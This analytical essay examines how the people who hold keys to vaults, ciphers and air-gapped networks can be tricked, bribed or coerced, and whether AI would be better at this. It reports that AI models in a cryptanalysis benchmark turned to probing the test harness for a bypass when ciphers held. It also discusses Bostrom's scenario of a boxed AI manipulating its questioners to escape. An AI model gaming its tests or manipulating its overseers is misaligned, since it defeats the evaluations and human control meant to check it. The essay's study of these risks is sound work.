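# Human operators as the route around physical and cryptographic barriers

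## How people come to hold the keys to strong barriers

A barrier is a physical or cryptographic protection, such as a vault, a cipher or a computer network with no outside connection. A good barrier is extremely hard to break by direct attack. But every barrier in use has keyholders, the people whose ordinary, authorised actions can open it or change who may open it. An attacker who cannot break the barrier can take the human route and target the keyholders instead. The human route includes social engineering, which means manipulating a person into an action or disclosure that helps the attacker, as well as bribes, threats and sincere argument.

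Thieves and spies have always got past barriers by exploiting the people in charge of them. AI systems give the subject some urgency because they now find flaws in ciphers that human experts missed for years. Some barriers seem not to weaken as attackers get smarter, but it is much less clear that the same is true of the people who look after them.

### Why a better thinker cannot guess a 128-bit key

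An intelligence-independent defence is a barrier whose strength against direct attack does not fall as the attacker gets better at reasoning. The usual example is AES-128, the most widely used version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. Its key is a string of 128 binary digits, so the number of possible keys is

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38.

An attacker who can test 10^18 keys a second would need, on average, 1.7 × 10^38 guesses to find a 128-bit key, which is half of all possible keys. That takes 1.7 × 10^20 seconds, or a little over 5 trillion years. Much faster hardware would still take too long. Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026) gives about 9 billion years for the search, which implies a machine making roughly 10^21 guesses a second and is still about twice the age of the Earth.

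In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda calculates how long it would take to search for a 64-bit key at five nanoseconds a guess. One processor would need nearly 3,000 years to try every value, but 65,536 processors sharing the work would need about 16 days, which is why cryptographers call 64-bit keys weak. For a 128-bit key, the same processors would need roughly 8 × 10^17 years. Quantum computers wouldn't make the search practical either. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, but the steps have to run one after another, and splitting the search across many machines loses much of the gain. Valsorda estimates that breaking AES-128 this way within ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running without a fault for the whole decade.

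Cleverness doesn't help an attacker guess a key that a computer drew at random, because every value is equally likely. The only other way to save work is to find a pattern in the cipher itself that lets the attacker skip some of the guesses. Cryptographers have looked for one for decades. The best published attack on the full cipher, from 2011, reduces the work from 2^128 to about 2^126.1, which is about a quarter of the original amount and still impossible in practice.

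AI systems put this to a fairly serious test in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on a weakened AES. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts usually practise on versions with fewer. The new attack covers seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier method, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, calls it a modest improvement on work from 2013, and the extra work each round adds supports his view. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attacks on five, six and seven rounds at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. Going from six rounds to seven therefore multiplies the work by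 about 2^60, while an 800-fold speed-up reduces it by a factor of less than 2^10. The full cipher has three more rounds.

Fluri and colleagues also had five leading models attack 191 cryptographic schemes, giving each model two hours per task. The models broke 14 full-strength schemes for which the literature had either no practical attack or only one too slow for the easier part of the test. AES was not among the 14. The models broke only two of them through a real flaw in the design, two through gaps in the specification, and ten through bugs in the published code. Given sixteen hours instead of two, the strongest model broke nine more full-strength schemes, again mostly through bugs. When a cipher held, most of the models stopped attacking it and spent the rest of their time probing the surrounding test software for a bypass.

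By November, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* that AI agents had found a collision in seven-round AES-128 hashing in about nine seconds on a laptop. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output, and in this kind of attack the attacker chooses the key. Someone trying to read a stolen archive has to recover a key that somebody else chose, which is much harder, so the result is weak evidence about the archive's security.

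Aumasson (2026) gives a reason to expect ciphers like AES to remain secure in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*. Their designers tried to remove every structure or symmetry that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply, which leaves a strong reasoner very little to work with. Public-key schemes, which use one key to lock and another to unlock, do rest on mathematical structure, and AI has made more progress against them. Aumasson reports that Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, cut the estimated strength of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. In November Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two newer public-key standards. CIRG, a group of academic and industry cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than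 2^1000 quantum operations. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that, despite a week of rumours, nobody has broken 2048-bit RSA, the older public-key system that protects much of online banking.

Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, though many capable people and some capable machines have failed to find one. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* quotes the German cybersecurity agency BSI, which says "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks it would be a miracle if all of today's cryptography came through unscathed. He may well be right about "all", but the evidence suggests that AES in particular will hold. For particular ciphers, it seems reasonable to treat security against attackers of any intelligence as a well-supported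 bet.

The bet covers only the cipher, not the program that runs it, and programs have bugs that a clever attacker can find. It also assumes a random key. Many systems instead compute the key from a passphrase that a person made up, so an attacker can skip the 3.4 × 10^38 keys and search the far smaller set of phrases that people tend to make up, where good guessing helps a great deal.

Someone who knows the passphrase can read it out over the telephone in a few seconds. IBM tells its customers to use keys of 128 bits or more, and to expect attackers who can't try every key to guess their password or trick them into giving up the key.

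### Why anyone holds a key at all

An organisation could easily build a barrier with no keyholders by encrypting its files and destroying the key. Nobody could then be tricked into opening the files, but nobody could read them either. Organisations want their barriers to open routinely for the right people, and that takes a surprising amount of human work.

Strong barriers still need people to enrol new users and to carry material in and out. A new employee has no password or badge yet, so the system can't recognise her, and a person must vouch for her on other grounds. The need for a courier is most obvious with a network that is kept disconnected for security. Its machines still need data and software, so someone has to carry them in on a drive.

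Maintenance also gives people access. A program that decrypts a file must handle the readable contents, so anyone who can replace the program can read them too. Someone has to write each update, and usually someone else has to install it. Vault doors jam and disks fail, and the people who repair them get closer to the contents than most of the staff ever do.

The remaining jobs involve more discretion. Rules written in advance never cover everything, so someone must be able to grant exceptions, such as when an auditor needs files tonight and the only person with access is on a plane. A company also can't accept losing ten years of records to one forgotten passphrase, so it keeps a recovery path, a procedure that restores access when a credential is lost, usually at someone's discretion. A company that lost the key to a weak cipher could hire someone to break it, but this isn't possible with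 a sound cipher, so the better the cipher, the stronger the case for keeping a spare key or a person who can issue one.

### The keyholders of one company archive

Suppose a company of 200 people keeps its contracts and payroll in an encrypted archive, and six people in finance and legal have the password. The following list uses the definition of a keyholder, so it includes anyone whose normal work could open the archive or change who may open it, not just the six people the company would probably name if asked who has access.

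| Keyholder | Ordinary action | How it could open the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and legal staff | Log in and read files | They can copy the files or pass on the password |
| System administrator | Adds users and sets permissions | An extra account looks like any other account |
| Help-desk worker | Resets lost passwords | The new password goes to whoever convinced the help desk |
| Personnel officer | Reports who has joined and in what role | A false entry leads to a real account |
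| Department head | Approves requests for access | One approval admits an outsider as a "consultant" |
| Backup operator | Stores copies and the recovery key | The copy and the key together are the archive |
| Laptop technician | Repairs staff computers | A program on the laptop can record the password |
| Engineers at the software supplier | Write and send updates | An altered update can leak files as it decrypts them |
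| Senior executive | Gives instructions to everyone above | Staff may carry out an unusual order without asking |
| Security guard | Lets visitors into the building | A visitor can reach a computer that someone left unlocked |

The guard is a borderline case because he can open the building but not the archive, and a company that locks its screens can leave him off the list. With one or two people in each of the other rows, roughly fifteen to twenty-five people can open this archive or get it opened, and some of them work for a different employer. Most have never seen the password, but they have the authority to do something that leads to access. The cipher works the same way whether they use that authority properly or not. If the help desk issues a new password to the wrong person, that person can decrypt the archive.

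The table overstates the danger in one respect, because it leaves out checks on the people listed. An approval might need a second signature, and logs might reveal the extra account within the hour. How well such checks work is a separate question from who is on the list, but a company needs the list to place them sensibly.

### Tricked, persuaded, bought, coerced

An attacker can trick, persuade, buy or coerce a keyholder. A tricked keyholder misunderstands what he is doing, as when a help-desk worker resets a password for a caller who sounds exactly like the finance director. The most common form of trickery is phishing, a message or call that tricks a person into giving up a credential or running something harmful. In the other three cases, the keyholder knows what the act will do. A persuaded keyholder acts from conviction, as when an administrator copies the contracts to an outsider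 because she has come to believe that the company is hiding a danger to the public. A backup operator who sells the recovery key for a year's salary has been bought, and a technician who installs a recording program because a stranger has threatened his children has been coerced.

Breaches with different motives can look identical from outside, with the same files leaving the same building. Security staff use the word "insider" for anyone with legitimate access who misuses it or lets another person misuse it, whatever the motive. But the motive determines which safeguards could work.

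Someone facing a trick is still on the company's side and would refuse if he understood, so anything that helps him understand may help, such as training, a rule to ring the director back on a known number, or a screen that states plainly what the button does. Training does nothing about the backup operator with a buyer, because he already understands the act. A course on warning signs might even teach him which signs to avoid showing. A smaller prize or a better chance of getting caught could change his mind, so the useful measures are limits on how much any one person can take and logs that he can't edit.

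Those measures work less well on the administrator who acts from conviction. She may have accepted that she will lose her job. A credible way to raise her concern inside the company or with a regulator might dissuade her when the threat of dismissal doesn't. The coerced technician wants to refuse but is afraid to, and harsher penalties just add a second threat. He needs a way to raise the alarm unseen or, better, a job in which he really can't do what the stranger wants, so that threatening him gains nothing.

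Real cases don't always fit a single category. An attacker might pay for a harmless-looking favour and then threaten to reveal the payment, which turns a bought keyholder into a coerced one. Still, asking which of the four categories a proposed safeguard would stop is a fair test of it. A few safeguards don't depend on the keyholder's motive, such as a rule that two people must approve an act, or a credential that its holder cannot hand over.

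### The question that remains

People disagree about whether security still depends on human judgement when intelligence alone can't defeat a barrier. Some hold that it always does, because a clever enough attacker can find someone with access who will open the barrier. Others think people are tougher than this suggests, because they resist when they would lose something by giving in. The engineer's view is that good design can stop security from depending on any one person's judgement, so that no single person's mistake or betrayal is enough. The disagreement is largely about facts: how far AI systems can move people to act, what it takes to bribe or coerce an insider, how well two-person rules work, and whether a credential can be made impossible to give away.

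## The case that the human route is always open

In October 2000 NIST announced which cipher would become AES. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000), whose own design had lost, wrote in his newsletter that he did not expect anyone ever to find an attack that could read traffic encrypted with the winner. But in the same issue he wrote that "only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people," and predicted that attacks on how people interpret information would become more serious than attacks on wires or software.

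His example was a forged email that August, which led a press-release service to announce that the chief executive of Emulex had resigned. The forger didn't need to break into anything, because nobody at the service checked the email. Emulex shares fell 61% before the hoax came out.

Kevin Mitnick had made a similar case to a US Senate committee in March of that year, six weeks after leaving prison for computer and wire fraud. He claimed that in twenty years he had got into every system he targeted except one. At Motorola, staff logged in with a fixed PIN and a code that changed every 60 seconds, so a stolen code was useless almost at once. Mitnick rang the operations centre each time he wanted to log in and asked for the current code. He then talked staff into opening an account for him, and got a reluctant engineer to give up his password by pretending to have it in front of him on a form,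 though the engineer had never filled one in.

Writers on superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, have taken the idea further. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI kept in a "box" with no access to the outside world. He expects it to escape through the people who question it. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes his explanation: "Human beings are not secure systems". Bostrom also lists "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*. An AI could use it, for example, to escape human control and win support.

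### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. An attacker needs only one of a barrier's keyholders (or, where the rules demand several, only that many).
2. Some trick, argument, bribe or threat would work on each keyholder.
3. Finding the right one for a particular person, and using it well, is a skill that improves with intelligence.
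4. Keyholders do not get harder to manipulate as attackers get cleverer.
5. So for any barrier, even an intelligence-independent one, there is some level of intelligence at which an attacker can get in through a keyholder.

The argument depends largely on the number of keyholders. If each of twenty people has an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even at 1% each, it is about 18%. Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) describes the same imbalance in military terms, saying that the defender has to cover every possible attack while the attacker picks one and concentrates on it.

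Time also helps the attacker, because a keyholder who would refuse now might agree after a bad year. Camp and Williams (2020), of Sandia National Laboratories, compared ten espionage cases with seven cases of insiders at nuclear sites. In both groups they found people who had acted after a divorce, a pay cut or a missed promotion. A background check at hiring can't detect later events like these.

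This arithmetic assumes that refusals cost the attacker nothing, which is generous. Suppose that each keyholder gives in with probability p, that each one who refuses reports the approach with probability r, and that the first report ends the attack. With twenty keyholders, the attacker's chance of success is then very close to

p / (p + (1 − p)r).

With p at 5% and r at 50%, the chance falls from 64% to just under 10%. An attacker who is twice as persuasive, with p at 10%, still fails more than four times out of five. Defenders could therefore gain more by getting people to report approaches than by making them a little harder to fool. It is unclear whether half of them would report. Camp and Williams found that colleagues rarely reported suspicious behaviour in the spy cases, and they found no successful example of reporting in the nuclear ones. Those cases may understate how often people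 would report here, because reporting a colleague is harder than reporting a stranger.

The claim that everyone would give in to something is hard to test, since a believer can explain any refusal by saying that the attacker used the wrong approach. The argument works without this claim when there are twenty keyholders, because one weak person is enough. The claim matters much more when a barrier has two or three carefully chosen keyholders, but in that case it is little more than a guess.

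### Does a better thinker manipulate people better?

The step from intelligence to manipulation makes this an argument about AI rather than about crime in general. One reason to accept that step is speed. According to Reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculated that an AI running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. During a ten-minute telephone call, it could spend about nineteen years considering what to say.

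Another reason is that an AI could get far more practice and feedback than any human confidence trickster has had. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, after which they would say whether it had changed their minds. The essay suggests that the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time with their target and plenty of information about them, are a lower bound on what is possible. It's reasonable to expect an AI to reach that level eventually, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations.

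The same essay also gives a good reason for doubt. People have always manipulated each other, and those who were easy to exploit presumably did worse, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work on everybody. The essay adds that MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, looked for such tricks without much success, though the search may not have been well run. Another problem is that the paid conversations would train an AI on what people say just after a chat, and saying that you agree with someone is very different from handing over a recovery key.

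The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a broader objection in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human compares to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but no corresponding control over it. His warning against assuming that power rises in step with intelligence seems right, but we can't learn much about manipulation from the comparison because elephants don't attempt it.

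A more specific limit is information. Nineteen years of thought about a stranger's voice won't reveal that his daughter is ill if nothing he has said or posted suggests it. Extra intelligence lets an attacker infer more from the available facts, so it should help most against people who have revealed a lot about themselves. In "AI box" games, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. These games are weak evidence on any of this, because someone who opens an imaginary box has far less to lose than a real keyholder.

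Intelligence probably helps most with deception. Persuading a keyholder means changing his mind about something he cares about, whereas Mitnick's engineer only had to hold one false belief during a telephone call, and he thought he was helping his employer the whole time.

### Why a modest advantage might be enough

Bostrom defines an AI as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could manage with much less persuasive ability, because it wouldn't need to win over any particular person. It could try many people and focus on those who responded.

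The essay is about seizing countries rather than getting past physical or cryptographic barriers. It notes that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took power with only human abilities, and argues that an AI could back many ambitious people, drop the ones who got nowhere and help the ones who made progress. Someone who can make many attempts needs less luck on each, the essay argues in response to the usual objection that such men were lucky. It adds that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance.

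The same reasoning applies to barriers. Suppose that one keyholder in a thousand will run a program that a friendly stranger sends him. An attacker who contacts ten thousand keyholders at different companies can expect about ten to do it, and a slightly more persuasive attacker who gets two in a thousand can expect twenty. Both can succeed without being able to persuade a keyholder of their choosing. Human fraudsters already work this way, but each has time to contact only a limited number of people. An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once might gain more from scale than from any special talent for persuasion.

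As evidence that people will respond, the essay cites "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases in which people form delusions around a chatbot and sometimes wreck their lives for it. The essay says these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that better models will affect a wider range of people. That may happen, but these people kept coming back to a chatbot, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a bank's vault manager would treat an unexpected message.

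The larger difficulty is that an attacker can rely on whoever responds only if many targets would do. A thief who will settle for any company's payroll can approach millions of people. Someone who wants one particular archive has perhaps twenty keyholders to approach, and quite possibly none of them is the one person in a thousand who would respond. He could widen the pool by recruiting people who know a keyholder, such as a spouse or a trusted colleague, but each extra link adds another way for the plan to fail and another person who might talk.

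Trying many people also makes an attacker more likely to be noticed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with an objection its author heard from a friend, that a computer doesn't fight back after someone finds a hole in it, whereas people notice odd events and adapt. An attacker who approaches ten thousand keyholders and wins over ten leaves 9,990 possible witnesses. The Emulex forger was caught within a day. Crypto-Gram similarly notes that attackers in war are usually at a disadvantage, even though they can choose where to strike.

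So the "slightly superhuman is enough" argument is strong when an attacker can settle for any barrier, and it suggests that some barriers will always let the wrong people through. It gives much less reason to think that a specific, well-run barrier with few keyholders will fail.

### Talk alone, or bribes and threats as well

People who argue about "superpersuasion" often mean different things by it. Some mean ordinary conversation that leaves the listener agreeing with the AI, while others also include bribery, blackmail and deception. Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides notice the difference.

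Believers in the talk-only version point out that different people fall for different persuaders. Someone who would never join a cult may still buy whatever a certain kind of salesman offers. An AI that could imitate every successful persuader, and pick the right one for each listener, might reach most people without improving on any of them. This argument is fair, but it assumes that the skill lies in the words. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* objects that the cult leader Charles Manson also relied on drugs and power games, and that the same words work differently depending on who says them.

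The essay *my brush with superhuman persuasion* calls bribery and blackmail the most effective forms of persuasion, if the target believes the persuader will follow through. They can work even when the target doesn't think the act is good. An AI that could discover everyone's secrets, fears and wishes would know what to offer or threaten.

The broad version is much easier to believe. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004 after kidnapping the families of two managers. The thieves hardly needed eloquence, but the broad version also has less to do with intelligence. A kidnapping needs armed men, and a bribe needs money and a way to deliver it. A cleverer attacker can choose a better victim by working out who is in debt or has a secret, but still needs the means to act on this knowledge.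 Anyone who uses the broad sense to show that superpersuasion is possible shouldn't then use the narrow one to suggest that an attacker would need only a chat window.

### Four barriers that people got around

History offers plenty of cases in which the human route worked against a barrier that was holding up well.

Hans-Thilo Schmidt worked in the German Defence Ministry's cipher office and was short of money. In 1931 he offered his services to French intelligence. That November, in a hotel in the Belgian town of Verviers, he let a French officer photograph the manuals for Enigma, the German army's cipher machine, and received 10,000 marks. The manuals explained how to set up and operate the machine but not how its rotors were wired, and French and British codebreakers made no progress with them. The French passed them to Poland, along with Schmidt's lists of daily settings for September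 and October 1932. Around the end of that year the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used this material to work out the wiring.

The material Schmidt sold gave the Allies a head start on reading the Germans' secrets, but they still needed brilliant mathematics to make use of it. Accounts of his case often leave that step out. The human route and the direct attack are sometimes treated as alternatives, but in this case they worked together.

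John Walker, a US Navy communications officer with money troubles, is a purer example. In late 1967 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a key list, the sheet operators used to set a cipher machine each day. The Soviets gave him a few thousand dollars and agreed to a salary, reportedly $500 to $1,000 a week. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he kept supplying the Soviets through Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still serving. Prosecutors said Whitworth received about $332,000. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985 after his former wife reported him.

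By common estimates, the ring let the Soviet Union read more than a million messages. A key list works only for messages enciphered with its settings on the days it covers, so Walker had to keep delivering new lists for the Soviets to keep reading. They also needed working copies of the cipher machines, and North Korea's capture of the spy ship USS Pueblo in January 1968 probably helped with that. With the key lists and the machines, they could decipher a message just as the intended recipient would, however strong the cipher was.

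The control network at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, had no outside connection, so somebody must have carried in Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged the plant's centrifuges. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who helped to get the program inside, most likely on a USB drive. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, reported instead that the recruit was a Dutch engineer who had installed water pumps containing the code.

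Natanz is weak evidence about recruitment, because the carrier may not have been a recruit or may not have known what he was carrying. The two versions of the story differ on who the man was and what he brought in, and the Dutch engineer died in 2009, so nobody can ask him. Ralph Langner, one of the first specialists to analyze Stuxnet, objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of it. Later versions of the program spread through the infected computers of Iranian contractors who didn't know they were helping.

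In 2007 a thief got into a bank vault in Antwerp's diamond district by winning the staff's trust rather than breaking the lock. Calling himself Carlos Hector Flomenbaum and posing as a diamond trader, he had been a customer of the ABN Amro branch there for about a year. He brought the staff chocolates and became a familiar face, and the bank gave him a card that opened the vault outside normal hours. One weekend in March he emptied several safe-deposit boxes of diamonds worth about €21 million, without drilling or threatening anyone. The passport he had shown the bank turned out to be stolen.

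### What the nuclear thefts can tell us

Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody noticed the material disappear, and they think insiders were responsible for those too. In a database of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards themselves committed 41%.

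In one of the best-documented nuclear cases, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, Russia, had stolen 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 1992. According to Camp and Williams, he removed a little at a time while his colleagues were out of the room. He had worked at the plant for many years, and everyone trusted him.

An insider share of 100% means that insiders committed every successful theft. It doesn't show that people always give way, because it doesn't measure how many people with access would steal. If insiders commit all ten successful thefts, the share is 100% whether ten thousand people have access or a million. The share would also be high if fences and armed guards worked so well that outsiders rarely tried, leaving trusted people as the remaining way in. Bunn and Sagan say that serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security, but they want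 strong precautions because a single theft could be catastrophic.

### Nobody keeps a list of refusals

All of this evidence underrepresents refusals. A keyholder who gives way and is found out may become the subject of a trial, an inquiry and eventually a book, but one who turns a stranger away usually leaves no record, and may not even realise what the stranger wanted. Walker's story shows that the human route existed in the US Navy, but not how many sailors Soviet officers approached in those years or how many of them refused.

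Some successes are missing as well. Luch didn't know that its uranium was gone, and Camp and Williams note that police caught Smirnov only through a chance encounter. Walker spied for more than seventeen years before he was caught. Bunn and Sagan think secrecy has probably hidden other serious nuclear cases from them, and Camp and Williams count fewer than ten publicly known, real cases inside nuclear facilities. Because we don't know how many refusals or undetected successes there were, we can't calculate a success rate or even say in which direction the known cases are biased.

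Mitnick's near-perfect record has a similar problem. It is his own account, and he chose his targets. It also counts systems rather than people. He told the senators that an attacker gathers information by calling several people inside an organisation, so the record would not show that one employee refused to help if another did. His success also reflects his skill at talking to employees. In the spoken evidence that PBS excerpted as *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, he said that he rarely needed a technical attack, but that most hacking by other people exploited flaws in software.

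It is also hard to generalise from the spy cases to superhuman manipulation, because many of the spies volunteered. Schmidt and Walker both did, as did six of the ten spies whom Camp and Williams studied, and money was a motive for seven of the ten. Recruiters won over the other four. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes, a senior US defence analyst who acted from conviction, and a Ghanaian lover recruited the CIA employee Sharon Scranage. But nobody had to outwit Walker, who was in debt and had a key list to sell. Cases like his show that some keyholders are willing to sell, but they provide very little evidence about whether a brilliant talker could make a loyal keyholder willing.

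A cleverer attacker might not have to wait for volunteers. For every Walker who goes to an embassy, there may be several people with the same debts and access who never do, perhaps because they are frightened or don't know whom to ask. An AI system that could identify these people from what they post and buy could approach them instead. This seems the most plausible way for greater intelligence to give attackers more people to recruit, and it doesn't require exceptional persuasiveness. How many more depends on how many would accept, and intelligence services don't publish how often people refuse their offers.

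## The case that people resist when compliance costs them

A keyholder who opens a barrier for a stranger risks losing a job or a pension, or spending several years in prison. Some people cite these risks as a reason to doubt that attackers can always get past a barrier through its human operators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

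Narayanan and Kapoor think machines far outperform people only where human limits, such as speed in chess, matter a great deal, and that few real-world tasks are like that. In many others, chance decides so much of the outcome that skilled people already do about as well as anyone could. They put election forecasting and persuasion in this second group. The reasoning fits elections better, because nobody can deduce next year's scandal, whereas a keyholder's debts, grudges and loyalties already exist and an attacker can find out about them. If persuasion has a limit, it more likely comes from the listener. When she can see that an act would harm her, better wording can do little to change her mind.

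Their complaint about the evidence is stronger. They discuss a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some tests only asked people after a chat whether they believed a claim. Others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without an AI persuading them. The stakes were much lower than for a vault manager asked to give a stranger the combination. The researchers said they were measuring what the model could do, not running a social science experiment.

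The 2026 experiments tested AI against much better human persuaders but raised the stakes much less. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat professionals even at raising real money for charity, but many people give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis nine months earlier in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), so neither of their essays takes account of this result.

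Two other writers have since considered the new results and argued that there is a limit to how persuasive AI can be. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds in a conversation, but thinks that getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a settled view harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory and found very few. When one American campaign sent chatbot messages to voters, only 1.7% replied, and only 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Only two or three voters in every thousand therefore stayed that long, whereas people in experiments have agreed in advance to listen.

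These figures are good evidence about attention but weak evidence about self-interest, because the voters had almost nothing to lose by replying to a text message. Ignoring strangers is also a weak defence for some keyholders. A help-desk worker has to answer the telephone and hear the caller out, and a guard has to talk to whoever comes to the gate. A backup operator who can leave strangers' messages unanswered is better protected.

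### Why people check harder when they have something to lose

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a reason why stakes should matter. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that people have "open vigilance", mental mechanisms that let them accept useful information while guarding against harmful beliefs. In 2024, on the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that communication can last only if both speakers and listeners gain from it on average, since listeners who mostly lost would evolve to stop listening. He thinks humans began less open to communication and could become more open because they became good at checking it, rather than beginning gullible and slowly learning suspicion. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, and our ancestors were probably similar.

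People first check a claim against what they already know. If the two clash, they tend to reject the claim unless a good argument or trust in the speaker overcomes their doubt. Trust depends partly on what the speaker stands to gain, so people doubt even a brother who tells them to fold when he is playing against them at poker. A stranger asking for a recovery key does badly on most of these checks.

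According to Mercier, people check a belief less carefully when it has no consequences for them. People who say the CIA carried out the September 11 attacks often do so in public without any sign of fear, though someone who really thought the agency was that ruthless would keep quiet. Mercier's point gives a psychological basis for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about tests in which participants have nothing to lose.

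Mercier also says that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds at all, so wearing someone down should not make them easier to convince. He cites the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners and made them study communism. He recalls that about two of them converted. The usual count is 21 Americans who chose to stay, compared with more than 4,000 who went home. But the captors also got dozens of American airmen to sign false confessions to germ warfare. That is less reassuring, because most of Mercier's evidence is about beliefs, and an attacker only needs a keyholder to take one action, whatever the keyholder believes.

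Vigilant people can still be persuaded by a good argument, even when they have a great deal to lose. Mercier's favourite example of an open mind is the group of mathematicians who, in his telling, gave up their life's project as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that it could not succeed. High stakes make people check an argument more carefully, which protects a keyholder from bad arguments but gives her much less protection from a false one that she can't tell from a good one.

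People do sometimes fall for things when the stakes are high. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, put several cases to Mercier, including useless medical treatments and day trading. Mercier replied that the demand comes first, because people in pain want to do something about it and sellers mostly influence which treatment they choose. That seems plausible, but it suggests that an attacker can look for what a keyholder already wants and offer a version of it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's claim that people are much less gullible than their reputation, but finds his further claim, that deception is therefore fairly rare and unsuccessful, far less persuasive. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet, and no one ever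 answered at the number on the man's business card.

### How organisations adapt

Even if a new trick works at first, people may learn to resist it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, for which they consider the most effective defences to be email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training. Defenders developed these over decades against human attackers and can strengthen them against AI, partly by using AI themselves. Mercier argues that individuals also learn, and stop listening to a source once they discover it has misled them.

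People can learn from a deception only after someone notices it, though, and the US Navy failed to detect John Walker's spying for more than seventeen years. Distrust also works best against an attacker who comes back under the same name. A caller who imitates the finance director damages the director's credibility rather than his own, and can imitate someone else next time. A company can adapt by refusing to accept a voice as proof of identity, but it is then relying more on a better procedure than on sharper judgement.

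Adaptation also protects later targets more than the first. This seriously hinders thieves who use the same trick on thousands of companies, because each failure may warn the rest. But someone who wants one particular archive can save a new trick for it.

### Keyholders who refuse and report

Keyholders can also be a defence. In the summer of 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada to see an acquaintance who worked at Tesla's factory there. He offered the man money, eventually $1 million, to install malware on Tesla's network so that Kriuchkov's associates could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. He then kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents recorded their conversations. The FBI arrested Kriuchkov in August, and he pleaded guilty the following March.

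No email filter could have stopped this plan, because it began with a conversation between two people who knew each other. A technical barrier can block an attacker and still leave him free to try elsewhere, but this employee's report put the recruiter in jail. The case also shows that someone can turn down a financially very attractive offer, though not how often that happens. According to the FBI's complaint, Kriuchkov claimed that his group had done the same thing at other companies, and that one insider who had helped them more than three years earlier still worked for his employer. He had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but the claim could have been true.

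Mercier told 80,000 Hours that an employee who sees the boss shredding documents will usually say nothing, for fear of losing his job, or at most contact a journalist anonymously. An employee who has accepted a free trip from a stranger may also keep quiet, because he worries about how accepting it will look. In the earlier example, each of the twenty keyholders had a 5% chance of giving in, and half of those who refused reported the attacker. If only one in ten of them reports him, his chance of success rises from just under 10% to about a third.

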